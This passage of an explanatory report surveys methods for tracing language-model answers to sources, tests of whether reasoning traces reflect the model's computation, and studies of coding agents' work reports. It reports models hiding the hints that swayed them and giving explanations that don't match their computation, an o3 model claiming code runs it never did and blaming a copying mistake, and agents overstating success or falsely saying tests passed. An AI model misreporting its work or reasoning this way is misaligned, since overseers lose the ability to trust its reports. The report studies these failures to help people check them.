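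Each copy's Shapley value also shrinks as copies multiply. If seven sites carry the same figures and share a total of 0.7, each gets 0.1, and a reviewer who ignores scores below 0.2 will discard all seven. Repeating a text also increases its combined share of the credit. If six of the seven sites carry a company's press release and the seventh carries its annual report, the press release gets 0.6 in total and the report gets 0.1.

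Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, object to this because it can give the impression that many independent sources agreed. In their example, one passer-by tells a woman looking for a café to turn left, and a second repeats it. They think an explanation of why she turned left should mainly credit the first passer-by. Their method, RISE, scores each text by how much information it adds about the output once all the other texts are known.

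By RISE's own mathematics, exact duplicates both score zero, as they do under leave-one-out, so neither gets credit. The RISE paper also claims that adding a redundant text leaves the other texts' scores unchanged, which can't be right if adding an exact copy of text A reduces A's score to zero. RISE may still be useful for spotting texts that a system could leave out.

### How often copies matter

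In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied two collections of questions about long documents with charts and tables, looking for copies of the facts needed to answer the questions. In one collection, about 20% of questions had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the location the benchmark listed as its source. Financial reports were especially repetitive, with copies for 14 of 26 questions. A language model did the annotation, and two people who reviewed a sample mostly agreed with it but found some copies it had missed.

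The researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly and covered up the listed source. Among questions where the input also contained a copy of the source, 41% to 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when only the listed source was covered but became wrong when every known copy was covered. In these cases, someone who tested only the listed source would have judged it unnecessary and might have concluded that the answer came from somewhere else. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, but the effect was large for all four models.

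Covering all the copies together is a sensible remedy because it tests whether the answer depends on the fact, though, as Yuan and colleagues stress, no pattern of covering can show which copy the model used. Covering the copies that software found automatically had 78% of the effect of covering the annotated ones.

Grouping copies doesn't help when an answer depends on many different documents. Suppose a system has reports from twelve branches, nine of which grew, and writes "Most branches grew." If we delete one growing branch's report, eight of the remaining eleven branches still grew, so the statement still holds. Leave-one-out may therefore score all twelve reports near zero, even though the statement depends on them and no two contain the same information. ContextCite may also perform poorly, because its sparse fit works best when a statement depends mainly on a few sources.

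### Memory as a competing source

Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that if a model answers from its training, context attribution would credit no part of the context. Duplicate documents can also all score zero, because deleting one leaves the others. Running the model again with every relevant document deleted distinguishes the two cases. In the example with A and B, the probability falls to 0.2, so the documents mattered. If it had stayed at 0.9, the model could have produced the answer from memory.

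The test shows only that the model could have answered without the document. When the document was there, the model may still have taken the answer from it.

Trinh and colleagues tested how much a model's memory affects the scores by training models further on cybersecurity texts and scoring the same passages before and after. The extra training doesn't change how well a passage supports an answer, but it changed the rankings considerably. Agreement between the rankings before and after was between 0.34 and 0.56 on a measure that gives most weight to the top few places and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM generally gave lower scores after the training. A reviewer who discards low-scoring passages could therefore lose good evidence because the model had already learned the information.

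They then adapted the scores to label each passage as new to the model or already in its weights. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The test may be somewhat unfair, because the labels recorded which collection a passage came from, and a model can still read a passage in its input even if it has trained on it. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the scores contain this information.

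A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, may do better at deciding whether an answer came from the context or from memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on facts they could recall from memory, alongside unrelated passages, and the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory. This is reassuring, since an unrelated passage can't have supplied the answer. When memory and the passage would each have sufficed, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage, but this result is harder to judge because nobody knows how many of those answers actually came from there.

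### Damaged inputs

Deletion methods measure how a model responds to text with sentences missing, which can be unnatural. For example, in "Revenue was 480 million in 2024. It rose by 60 million the following year," deleting the first sentence leaves "it" with nothing to refer to. The answer's probability may fall partly because the second sentence no longer makes sense, but leave-one-out attributes the whole fall to the first. ContextCite randomly removes about half of the sentences each time, so it often breaks references like this.

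Methods also differ in how they delete words. ContextCite cuts them out. AT2's training leaves them in place but stops the model from attending to them. Liaw and colleagues fade them out gradually, and note that researchers haven't agreed on how to do this and that some ways of fading would break their guarantee. Two tools can therefore give different results for the same answer without either being wrong.

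### Matching text in the training data

If an answer came from parametric memory, the input contains no document to delete. A reviewer might search the training data instead. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for this. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The data for the largest model at the time contained 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

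The tool finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, as long as it doesn't cross the end of a sentence and isn't part of a longer match. It estimates how rare each stretch is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, then keeps the rarest, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. For each stretch it keeps, it fetches up to ten documents and ranks them by how many words they share with the question and answer. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length because the developers sorted the training data in advance, like the words in an index.

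When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the tool found documents containing that phrase. It can often also give the address of the original web page, so a reader can judge whether the page is credible. This makes the tool useful for looking for evidence after a model has answered from memory.

Finding the phrase on a page doesn't show that the model learned it there. "Revenue grew 12.5% in 2025" may appear in the reports of a dozen unrelated companies. The model may also have learned the fact from a page that worded it differently, or composed the phrase itself from common words. Liu and colleagues say that users shouldn't treat the matching documents as causes of the output or as support for it. A matching document might quote the phrase to deny it.

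Word-for-word search also misses text that someone has lightly altered. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables, which doesn't change what the program does. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than another method did, because the new names broke the match into short fragments that many files share.

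### Estimating influence on the weights

Influence functions address the causal question directly. They estimate how the probability of a statement would change if one training text had counted slightly more or less in training. Koh and Liang introduced them to modern machine learning in 2017. For a statement *s* and a training text *z*, the basic formula is

influence(z, s) = ∇log p(s)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇log p(z)

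The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, a list with one number per weight. Training on *z* pushes the weights in the direction ∇log *p*(*z*), and moving them in the direction ∇log *p*(*s*) would make the statement more probable. If the two directions are similar, training on *z* helped to produce *s*. *H* is a table of how sharply the total training error rises as the weights move away from their final values, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the parts of a push that would raise that error most sharply.

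For example, suppose a model has two weights, the direction for *s* is (2, 1), and *H* is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.5, so the rest of the data constrains the first weight strongly and the second weakly. A text that pushes only the first weight, (1, 0), has an influence of 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5. A text that pushes only the second, (0, 1), has an influence of 1 × 1 / 0.5 = 2, four times as much, although its push agrees less well with the direction for *s*.

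The formula compares directions in the space of weights, and a text can move the weights in a direction that makes a statement more likely without stating the fact itself. A page about a different company may have taught the model to write sentences of the form "Revenue grew 12.5% in 2025" and so made this one more likely. A page that does state the fact can have very little influence. If the trained model already predicts the page well, the page's gradient is close to zero. When a fact appears on a thousand pages, the model's statement of it may depend very little on any one of them. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) makes the same point about leave-one-out, under which two owners of nearly identical texts would both score about zero.

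This makes it hard to define a good result. *TRAK* (2023) presents a faster method based on gradients and uses a benchmark in which researchers train a model on short encyclopedia-style texts and note which facts it gets right only after this training. An attribution method passes if it finds the texts that state those facts. But a method could correctly identify the texts that most affected the model and still do badly, because some of those texts may state something else.

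The other obstacle is the amount of computation. For a model with eight billion weights, *H* has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody computes it in full. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) used an approximation to reach models with up to 52 billion weights. It found that for larger models, the most influential texts tended to resemble the output more in theme than in wording, which is another reason not to expect influence and word-for-word matching to identify the same texts.

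Even with an approximate *H*, influence functions require computing a gradient for every training text under consideration, and Liu and colleagues regard them as impractical for trillions of tokens. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error and that the change is small. Neither assumption holds exactly for a large language model when someone removes a whole group of texts.

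A newer algorithm by Sam Gunn (2026) has a guarantee for deleting groups of texts. According to Liaw and colleagues, the number of training runs it needs grows with 1/ε², so halving the permitted error ε roughly quadruples the number of runs. Nearly all reviewers lack the resources for even one training run of a large model.

Reviewers outside the company that built a model usually can't trace a statement to the training data, because developers often keep that data private, and influence functions also require the model's weights. They can still delete documents from the input and ask the question again, but without the model's output probabilities they will notice only changes that alter the answer's wording.

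## Whether written reasoning matches the model's computation

Few people who receive an answer can delete documents from the model's input or read its output probabilities, but they may get a reasoning trace, such as the line "60 / 480 = 0.125" in the revenue example. Researchers use several experiments to test whether an answer came from what the model wrote, and the results depend a good deal on which experiment they run.

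### A trace as working memory

A language model writes one token at a time, reading all the text so far and doing a limited amount of computation for each token. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard. Her memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets she can read the board and add one word. She would write down the numbers she needs later, but she would do some of the work in her head and might use abbreviations only she understands, so someone who walked in afterwards could easily misread the board.

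A language model carries only the text from one token to the next. (Software usually stores some intermediate results to save time, but the model could recompute them all from the text.) Written reasoning can therefore improve an answer by letting the model spread a long calculation over many tokens, but it doesn't necessarily describe that calculation.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in counting problems. Each number is a sum of products of the earlier ones. The sixth, for example, is

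42 = 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1

The program writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and it needs every number in the list to compute the next, but the list doesn't show any of the multiplication. A second program could add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 from each number it reads. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but anyone who assumed those were the numbers used in the calculation would be wrong about all of them. A third program could compute two numbers in each round and write down only the second.

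A reasoning trace can leave out steps, and its words can function differently for the model than for a reader. Unlike a log, which records what happened, a trace only has to contain the information required for the next step.

This argument shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Levy and colleagues go further and state without qualification that traces are not faithful explanations. They cite experiments in which models left out things that had affected their answers, and others in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still answered correctly. These experiments are good evidence that the written reasoning can differ from the computation. Still, there is an obvious reason to expect a model trained on human writing to use "60 / 480" to mean 60 divided by 480, since the people who wrote its training data used it that way.

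### Planting a hint

One family of tests puts something in the question that should sway the model, then looks for it in the trace:

1. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, say B.
2. She asks it again with a hint that points to D, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. If the answer changes to D, the hint probably caused the change, although a model can also change its answer by chance.
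4. She reads the trace to see whether the model mentioned the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in their 2023 paper *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. One of their hints was a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models almost never mentioned them and instead gave plausible reasons for the wrong option. Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried similar hints on models trained to reason before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

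METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, replied later that year that a trace can be informative despite such omissions. A model can follow the professor's advice without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the advice. METR made the hints harder to use, so that models had to reason from the hint to the answer. The models then nearly always showed that reasoning in the trace.

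Both results can be right, and which one matters depends on what a reviewer is looking for. If a user adds "I'd guess about 12%" to the question about revenue and the remark nudges the model towards its answer, the trace may not show this. But if the model has to combine revenue from six subsidiaries in four currencies, it probably has to write down the intermediate figures, and the reviewer can check them. METR's result also depends on how much a model can do without writing, which is likely to increase as models improve.

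Hint tests also have a practical problem. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models follow the hints less often. If a model ignores the hint, the test cannot measure whether its reasoning trace is faithful. The researchers also quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning.

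### Cutting and corrupting the trace

A hint test checks whether the trace mentions something that affected the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether the trace itself affected the answer. In some tests, they cut the trace short and had the model answer immediately. In others, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, replaced the trace with a row of dots, or reworded it.

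In the revenue example, a researcher might change the line to "60 / 480 = 0.15". If the model then answers 15%, it used the number in that line in the ordinary way. If it still answers 12.5%, it may have had the figure before it started writing, taken it from memory after the researcher changed the line, or corrected the mistake without comment. As with the two documents that contain the same revenue figures, removing one source of an answer doesn't show which source the model used when both were available.

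Lanham and colleagues found that how much a model relied on its written reasoning varied widely between tasks. On some tasks, the model usually gave the same answer even when it could write hardly any of its reasoning. Larger models relied on their written reasoning less on most tasks, presumably because they could answer more of the questions without it. This is some reason to doubt that better models will explain themselves better.

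Two of the other results are more encouraging. Rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of a trace didn't come only from the extra computation from extra tokens. Rewording a trace made little difference to accuracy, which is relevant to the second Catalan program. If the words had been a private code, rewording them would probably have scrambled it, so the useful information in those models' traces seems to have been in what the sentences meant.

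Those were older models, however. Developers now often train a model with rewards that depend only on its final answer, and Levy and colleagues note that such training requires only that the trace help the model earn the reward. The words in the trace could drift from their ordinary meanings without penalty.

A trace can also pass this test and fail the previous one. Suppose the professor's remark pushes a model towards D, and the model writes three reasons for D before answering D. Deleting the reasons might well change the answer, which would show that the trace mattered, but a reader wouldn't learn about the remark that produced the reasons.

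### Checking explanations against altered inputs

A third approach changes the input and compares the model's behaviour with what its explanation would lead one to expect. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) does this with photographs. Software removes one object, such as a backpack, and the model answers the same question about both versions. The researchers measure how far the answer probabilities moved:

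shift = ½ Σ |p before − p after|

If the probabilities of two possible answers change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5, the shift is ½ (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. Faithful explanations should mention the backpack more often when removing it causes a large shift, so the score is the correlation between the size of the shift and mentions of the backpack.

Across eight openly available models, reasoning written before the answer followed the shifts less closely than explanations written after it, contrary to what one might assume. The models sometimes left out an object whose removal changed their answer a great deal, and mentioned one whose removal hardly mattered. One possible reason is that step-by-step writing about a picture tends to list whatever is in it, while a short explanation picks out one or two things. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the result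 concerns prompted reasoning and may not hold for models trained to write reasoning traces.

The same study shows how a score can overstate the faithfulness of a model's explanations. An older scoring rule counts a failure only if the answer changes and the explanation leaves out the object. Suppose the answer changes in 50 of 1,000 picture pairs, and the explanation leaves out the object in 30 of those 50. The score is 1 − 30 / 1,000, or 97%, even though the model mentioned the object in only 20 of the 50 cases where the object changed the answer. In the study, scores under this rule were often close to the maximum because answers seldom changed.

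Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that altered inputs are a sound basis for such tests. Removing a comma or just asking again can change a model's answer. A model may also disregard the input. Some still predict the same sentiment for a review after researchers have deleted every word that expresses one. The photograph study addressed part of this objection by running pictures through the editing software without removing anything. Those pictures changed the answers less than pictures with an object removed.

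### What an explanation lets an observer predict

Mayne and colleagues ask for something more useful than a mention. If a model explains that it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, somebody who reads the explanation ought to be better at guessing what it will conclude about a younger patient. They test this as follows:

1. A model reads a description of a patient, gives a diagnosis and explains it.
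2. The researchers pick a second patient from the same dataset who differs from the first in at most two respects.
3. Another model, the predictor, reads the first patient's description, the diagnosis and the second patient's description, and guesses what the first model will conclude about the second patient.
4. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation in front of it.
5. The first model diagnoses the second patient, which shows whether each guess was right.

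Using real records avoids impossible patients, which an editing program can easily produce. The score is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove, net of any new ones they cause:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative one would mean that the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

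Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Explanations improved predictions for every model, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives gains of 11% to 36.5%. The main experiment used the explanations a user would see, but the conclusion also held with reasoning traces.

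This gain is good evidence that the explanations contain real information about how the models behave, but most of the predictors' errors remain. Some errors are unavoidable because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. Based on repeated runs, the highest possible gain for Qwen3-32B was 77.8%, but the actual gain was only 35.6%.

Despite the average, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation in roughly 6 to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would expect it to go straight on again with the men and women swapped, but it swerved into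 the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

The models seem mainly to have had trouble describing how they weighed the factors that mattered most to the task. Most of the failures don't fit the pattern that example suggests, of a model hiding a bias behind a respectable principle. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but no more common if they differed in sex or race. Moral dilemmas did, however, produce the lowest gain of the seven datasets, at 6%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes.

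Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of its source. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
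| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

A model's own explanations did better in every family, and Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is statistically solid, but the last column seems at least as important. Another model, with no access to the first one's workings, provided about nine tenths of the benefit just by giving reasons why somebody might reach that answer.

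Even the remaining tenth doesn't have to come from self-knowledge. A model that tends to overrate age will probably do so in both its diagnosis and its justification, because the same weights produce both. Its explanation would then fit its behaviour better than a stranger's would, even if the model had no access to how it reached the diagnosis.

The test is also limited to choices between two options, in cases where the models had no apparent reason to misreport their reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that an average of this kind may not be enough where the worst case matters.

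### How one model added 36 and 59

An explanation can predict a model's answers very well and still describe the wrong process. A clear example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for 36 + 59, it answered 95 without any written working.

Researchers found two parallel routes inside the model for adding 36 and 59. One estimated the total from rough sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other used only the last digits and contained what amounts to a memorised table entry, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither route is enough on its own, because the first leaves several candidates and the second allows any number ending in 5. Later layers combined the two to produce 95,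 the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its output described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, but the trace of the computation contained no carrying. Children learn the carrying method at school, and the model's training data presumably included thousands of descriptions of it.

A reader can't discover this mismatch by checking the explanation, because every step is correct and leads to 95. The prediction test wouldn't reveal it either. The school method and the two-route method give the same answer for every sum the model gets right, so an observer who believed the explanation would predict the model's answers almost perfectly. Only the model's occasional errors might reveal the mismatch, if a person carrying digits wouldn't make them.

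How much this mismatch matters depends on what the explanation is used for. A reader can follow the model's explanation to check that 36 + 59 is 95. But the same explanation would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model will still be reliable with nine-digit numbers. The school method it describes works for numbers of any length, while the rough estimate and table of last digits that the model actually uses may not.

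Haiku wrote its explanation after the answer, however, so the explanation could not have contributed to that answer. If Haiku had written out the carrying first, those tokens would have been in its input and could have led to the answer. The traced computation is also partly a reconstruction. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* stresses, the researchers read it from a substitute model, which they trained to imitate the original and built so that its parts were visible. They compensated by changing features and observing how the original model's output changed. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the answer, Austin. When they replaced that feature with one for California, the original model answered Sacramento. If the account of the intermediate step had been wrong, the change should not have had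 that effect.

### Reading the unwritten steps

Tracing a computation like this takes a lot of work for each prompt. Two methods from 2026 are meant to produce a readable account of a model's activations more quickly.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for words that a model is ready to say but hasn't said. For each layer, they measure how a small nudge to the activations would change the model's final output, now or later in the text, and average this over a thousand prompts. If *h* is the activation, *J* the average effect and *W* the model's own conversion from its final layer to words, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

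word scores = W · J · h

The words with the highest scores give a rough idea of what the model has in hand at that point.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but in the middle of the word "crookedly", the scores were high for "nine" at some layers and for "seven" at later ones. The model had done a two-step calculation without writing down either step, so a reviewer can't treat a step's absence from the trace as evidence that it didn't happen.

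The method also lets researchers change the components they find. When they asked the model to think of a sport, "Soccer" scored highly just before the model answered. They replaced the "Soccer" component of the activation with the "Rugby" component, and the model named rugby instead.

Models might explain themselves badly because only a small part of what they represent seems to control what they can report. In a further experiment, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part that their method captures and the rest. The captured part made up only 6 to 7% of the representation's variance. When they swapped this part for another concept's, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest with the same strength did so in 5%. In another example, the model continued a story in the past tense whether or not anyone asked about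 tense, so it was evidently using the information in both cases, but the word "past" appeared in the readout only when the question was about when events took place. Something like the rough-size route in the addition case might also be unavailable for report, though nobody has shown this.

The readout is therefore incomplete too. It can reveal steps that the model left out of its trace, but it covers the reportable part of the computation and may miss the rest for the same reason the trace does. It also handles only concepts that fit in a single token, and is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

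### Descriptions that identify a state

The second method produces whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first copy when the second rebuilds the activation accurately. The measure of success is

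variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations / error of always guessing the average)

A value of 0 means the descriptions are no help, and 1 means perfect rebuilding. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led researchers to training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers. When the same model ignored a rigged calculator and gave its own result, the descriptions suggested that it was using an answer it had worked out earlier, and a separate tracing method supported this.

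The descriptions also contain invented details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for their general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have nothing comparable for checking the more interesting claims about what the model is doing with the text.

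*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a critique by Šekrst and Geld, argues that the training can't make those claims accurate. For example, a description might name the apologetic vocabulary that triggers the state, such as "sorry", and then say that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the second copy to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part wouldn't lower the score, and replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower it only to the extent that the new wording made the rebuilt activation less accurate. The score rewards a description for picking out the right state, which it can do without correctly explaining what the model is doing.

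Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some contrary evidence. Deleting a single true claim from a description damaged the rebuilding more than deleting a false one. But the effect was weak, and deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting one on an unrelated subject. The critique's interpretation is that the score tracks closeness of subject more than truth. All the deleted claims were about the text, so the experiment doesn't test claims about the model's reasoning.

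People can also use the descriptions to change the model's output, which is stronger evidence for the method. In a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit" before it began the second line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description, changed the related words to match, rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model dropped "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. This supports the claim about planning because the edit could have failed to change the rhyme. Since the evidence comes from the intervention, a reviewer would need a similar test for every other claim they wanted to rely on.

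The critique is most persuasive about cases that nobody can test in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their method to investigate whether a model suspects it is being tested. The descriptions mentioned testing more often when the model was being tested, and less often after the researchers made the test more realistic. This shows that something inside the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but it might be a suspicion or only a response to the stiff formatting of a test prompt. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), obscures this uncertainty by calling activations an encoding of "Claude's thoughts". The research paper more cautiously treats the descriptions as hypotheses, which seems right.

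### What people outside the company can test

All of this requires the model's weights, which companies don't release for their leading commercial models. Users of commercial products usually see only a summary of the trace, often written by another model, and the summary can omit the line that contained the mistake. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

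An outsider can't alter a reasoning trace that the company hides, but can still change the question and check the answer. Suppose the system says it divided the increase in revenue by the 2024 figure. If a reviewer changes that figure to 500 million in a copy of document A and asks again, the stated method gives 8%. If the system still answers 12.5%, the explanation doesn't hold for the altered report, and the reviewer has reason to doubt it for the original. If it answers 8%, the explanation has passed one test. The reviewer would learn more from a few harder tests, such as a year in which revenue fell or a report that lists the years in reverse order, than from carefully rereading the summary.

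## Whether agents did the checks they report

An agent that has finished a task usually writes a work report, its own account of what it did and what it verified. It may have edited dozens of files and run hundreds of commands, and the person who set the task has probably watched little of this. A sentence such as "I tested this" saves that person a lot of work if it is true.

A model generates a statement that tests passed the same way it generates any other sentence. If a test ran, having the result in the model's input makes an accurate report more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Reports of finished programming work often end with a line about passing tests, so a model may well write such a line when no test ran.

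Suppose a company has an agent write a program that calculates revenue growth from annual reports, and the agent reports, "All tests pass, so the program can handle any report." Several things could be wrong with this:

- The agent never ran the tests.
- It ran them, then changed the program and didn't run them again.
- It ran them and one failed.
- All the tests passed, but they included only companies whose revenue had risen.

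The wording is the same each time. In the last case "all tests pass" is even true, and only the conclusion is unjustified.

### Invented code runs

In April 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, an early study of checks that a model reported but never ran. The researchers talked to an early version of OpenAI's o3 without giving it a tool for running code, and it often claimed to have run code anyway. In one conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, it gave a large number and claimed to have tested it and found it was prime. When the user pointed out that it wasn't, the model blamed a copying mistake.

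That was an old model, and the researchers were looking for this behaviour. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a test that compares newer agents' final messages with their command logs. The agents worked on small programming projects, each with a shortcut that made the work look finished but would fail a hidden check. Most of the 14 systems never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, though Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. Each system had only 12 runs, however, so a clean record isn't very reassuring. A system that did this one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of a clean record.

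### Mistakes that agents admitted

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied how reports go wrong in ordinary work. They used SWE-chat, a collection of coding-agent session logs that programmers agreed to publish. They started with 1,221 annotations of inaccurate self-reporting from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and kept only the cases where the user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted the error or corrected the claim. This left 395 claims. The researchers couldn't tell from the logs what was wrong with 56 of them, and sorted the other 339 into four categories.

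| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | A plugin passed a startup test against a stand-in for the real program. The agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung. |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent explained that a tool doesn't print its closing message in a trial run. The user had a trial run in which it did. |
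| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check concerned the previous version. |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to more than one category.

In one case of overstated success, an agent had to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a software project. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user objected that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent uploaded the work again under the expected name, but this changed nothing. It eventually found that it had sent the work to the project's main repository, but the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy. It then sent the work to that copy and confirmed that the pull request contained it.

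The 225 tests did pass, but they couldn't have caught this mistake because they tested the code, not where the agent had sent it.

Only 21 of the 339 claims (6.2%) misreported the outcome of a check. In one of these, the agent ran a program that looks for errors in code and kept only the line of output showing that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." But the program can print that line even when it has found problems, and a later run revealed a formatting error. Far more often, agents had done real work but overstated what it achieved. In 110 claims, they said something was complete or correct when part of it was missing or wrong, and in 56 they treated a real edit or a limited test as proof that a feature worked.

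These proportions don't show that invented checks are rare. Users discover a false claim without looking for it when they restart a program and it hangs, but they have little reason to ask whether the tests ran if the program happens to work. An agent that refused to admit its mistake would also be missing from the collection.

Resolving a case took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. The recorded time leaves out what users spent between the agent's messages, so they lost more time than it shows. But it includes time the agent spent finishing work it had left undone, which would have been needed anyway. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other SWE-chat sessions, though a program that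 still doesn't work would annoy people even if the agent had reported it honestly.

### How often reports contain unfaithful claims

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions, since every admitted case contains a disputed claim by design. They took one report from each session where they could. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the logs or clearly went beyond what the logs established. Of the 435 reports they kept, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one such claim.

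The share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower. Yang and colleagues don't state it, but their detection rates imply that 484 of 2,356 claims, or about one in five, were unfaithful. Most of them, at least 336, came from the 57 reports with three or more unfaithful claims. The 62 reports with one and the 43 with two account for at most 148. Someone who finds one unfaithful claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the rest.

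Yang and colleagues present the 37.24% as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. Because they took one report per session, reports from long sessions were less likely to be selected. The annotators may also have missed unfaithful claims, or lacked the records to settle them, so the true share in the sample could be higher. The programmers had all chosen to publish their logs, so agents working on private company code might do better or worse.

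Tang and colleagues collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected or pushed back against an agent, and 22.58% of those episodes involved inaccurate self-reporting. Because the sample includes only episodes where a developer objected, the percentage doesn't measure how often agents' reports are false overall.

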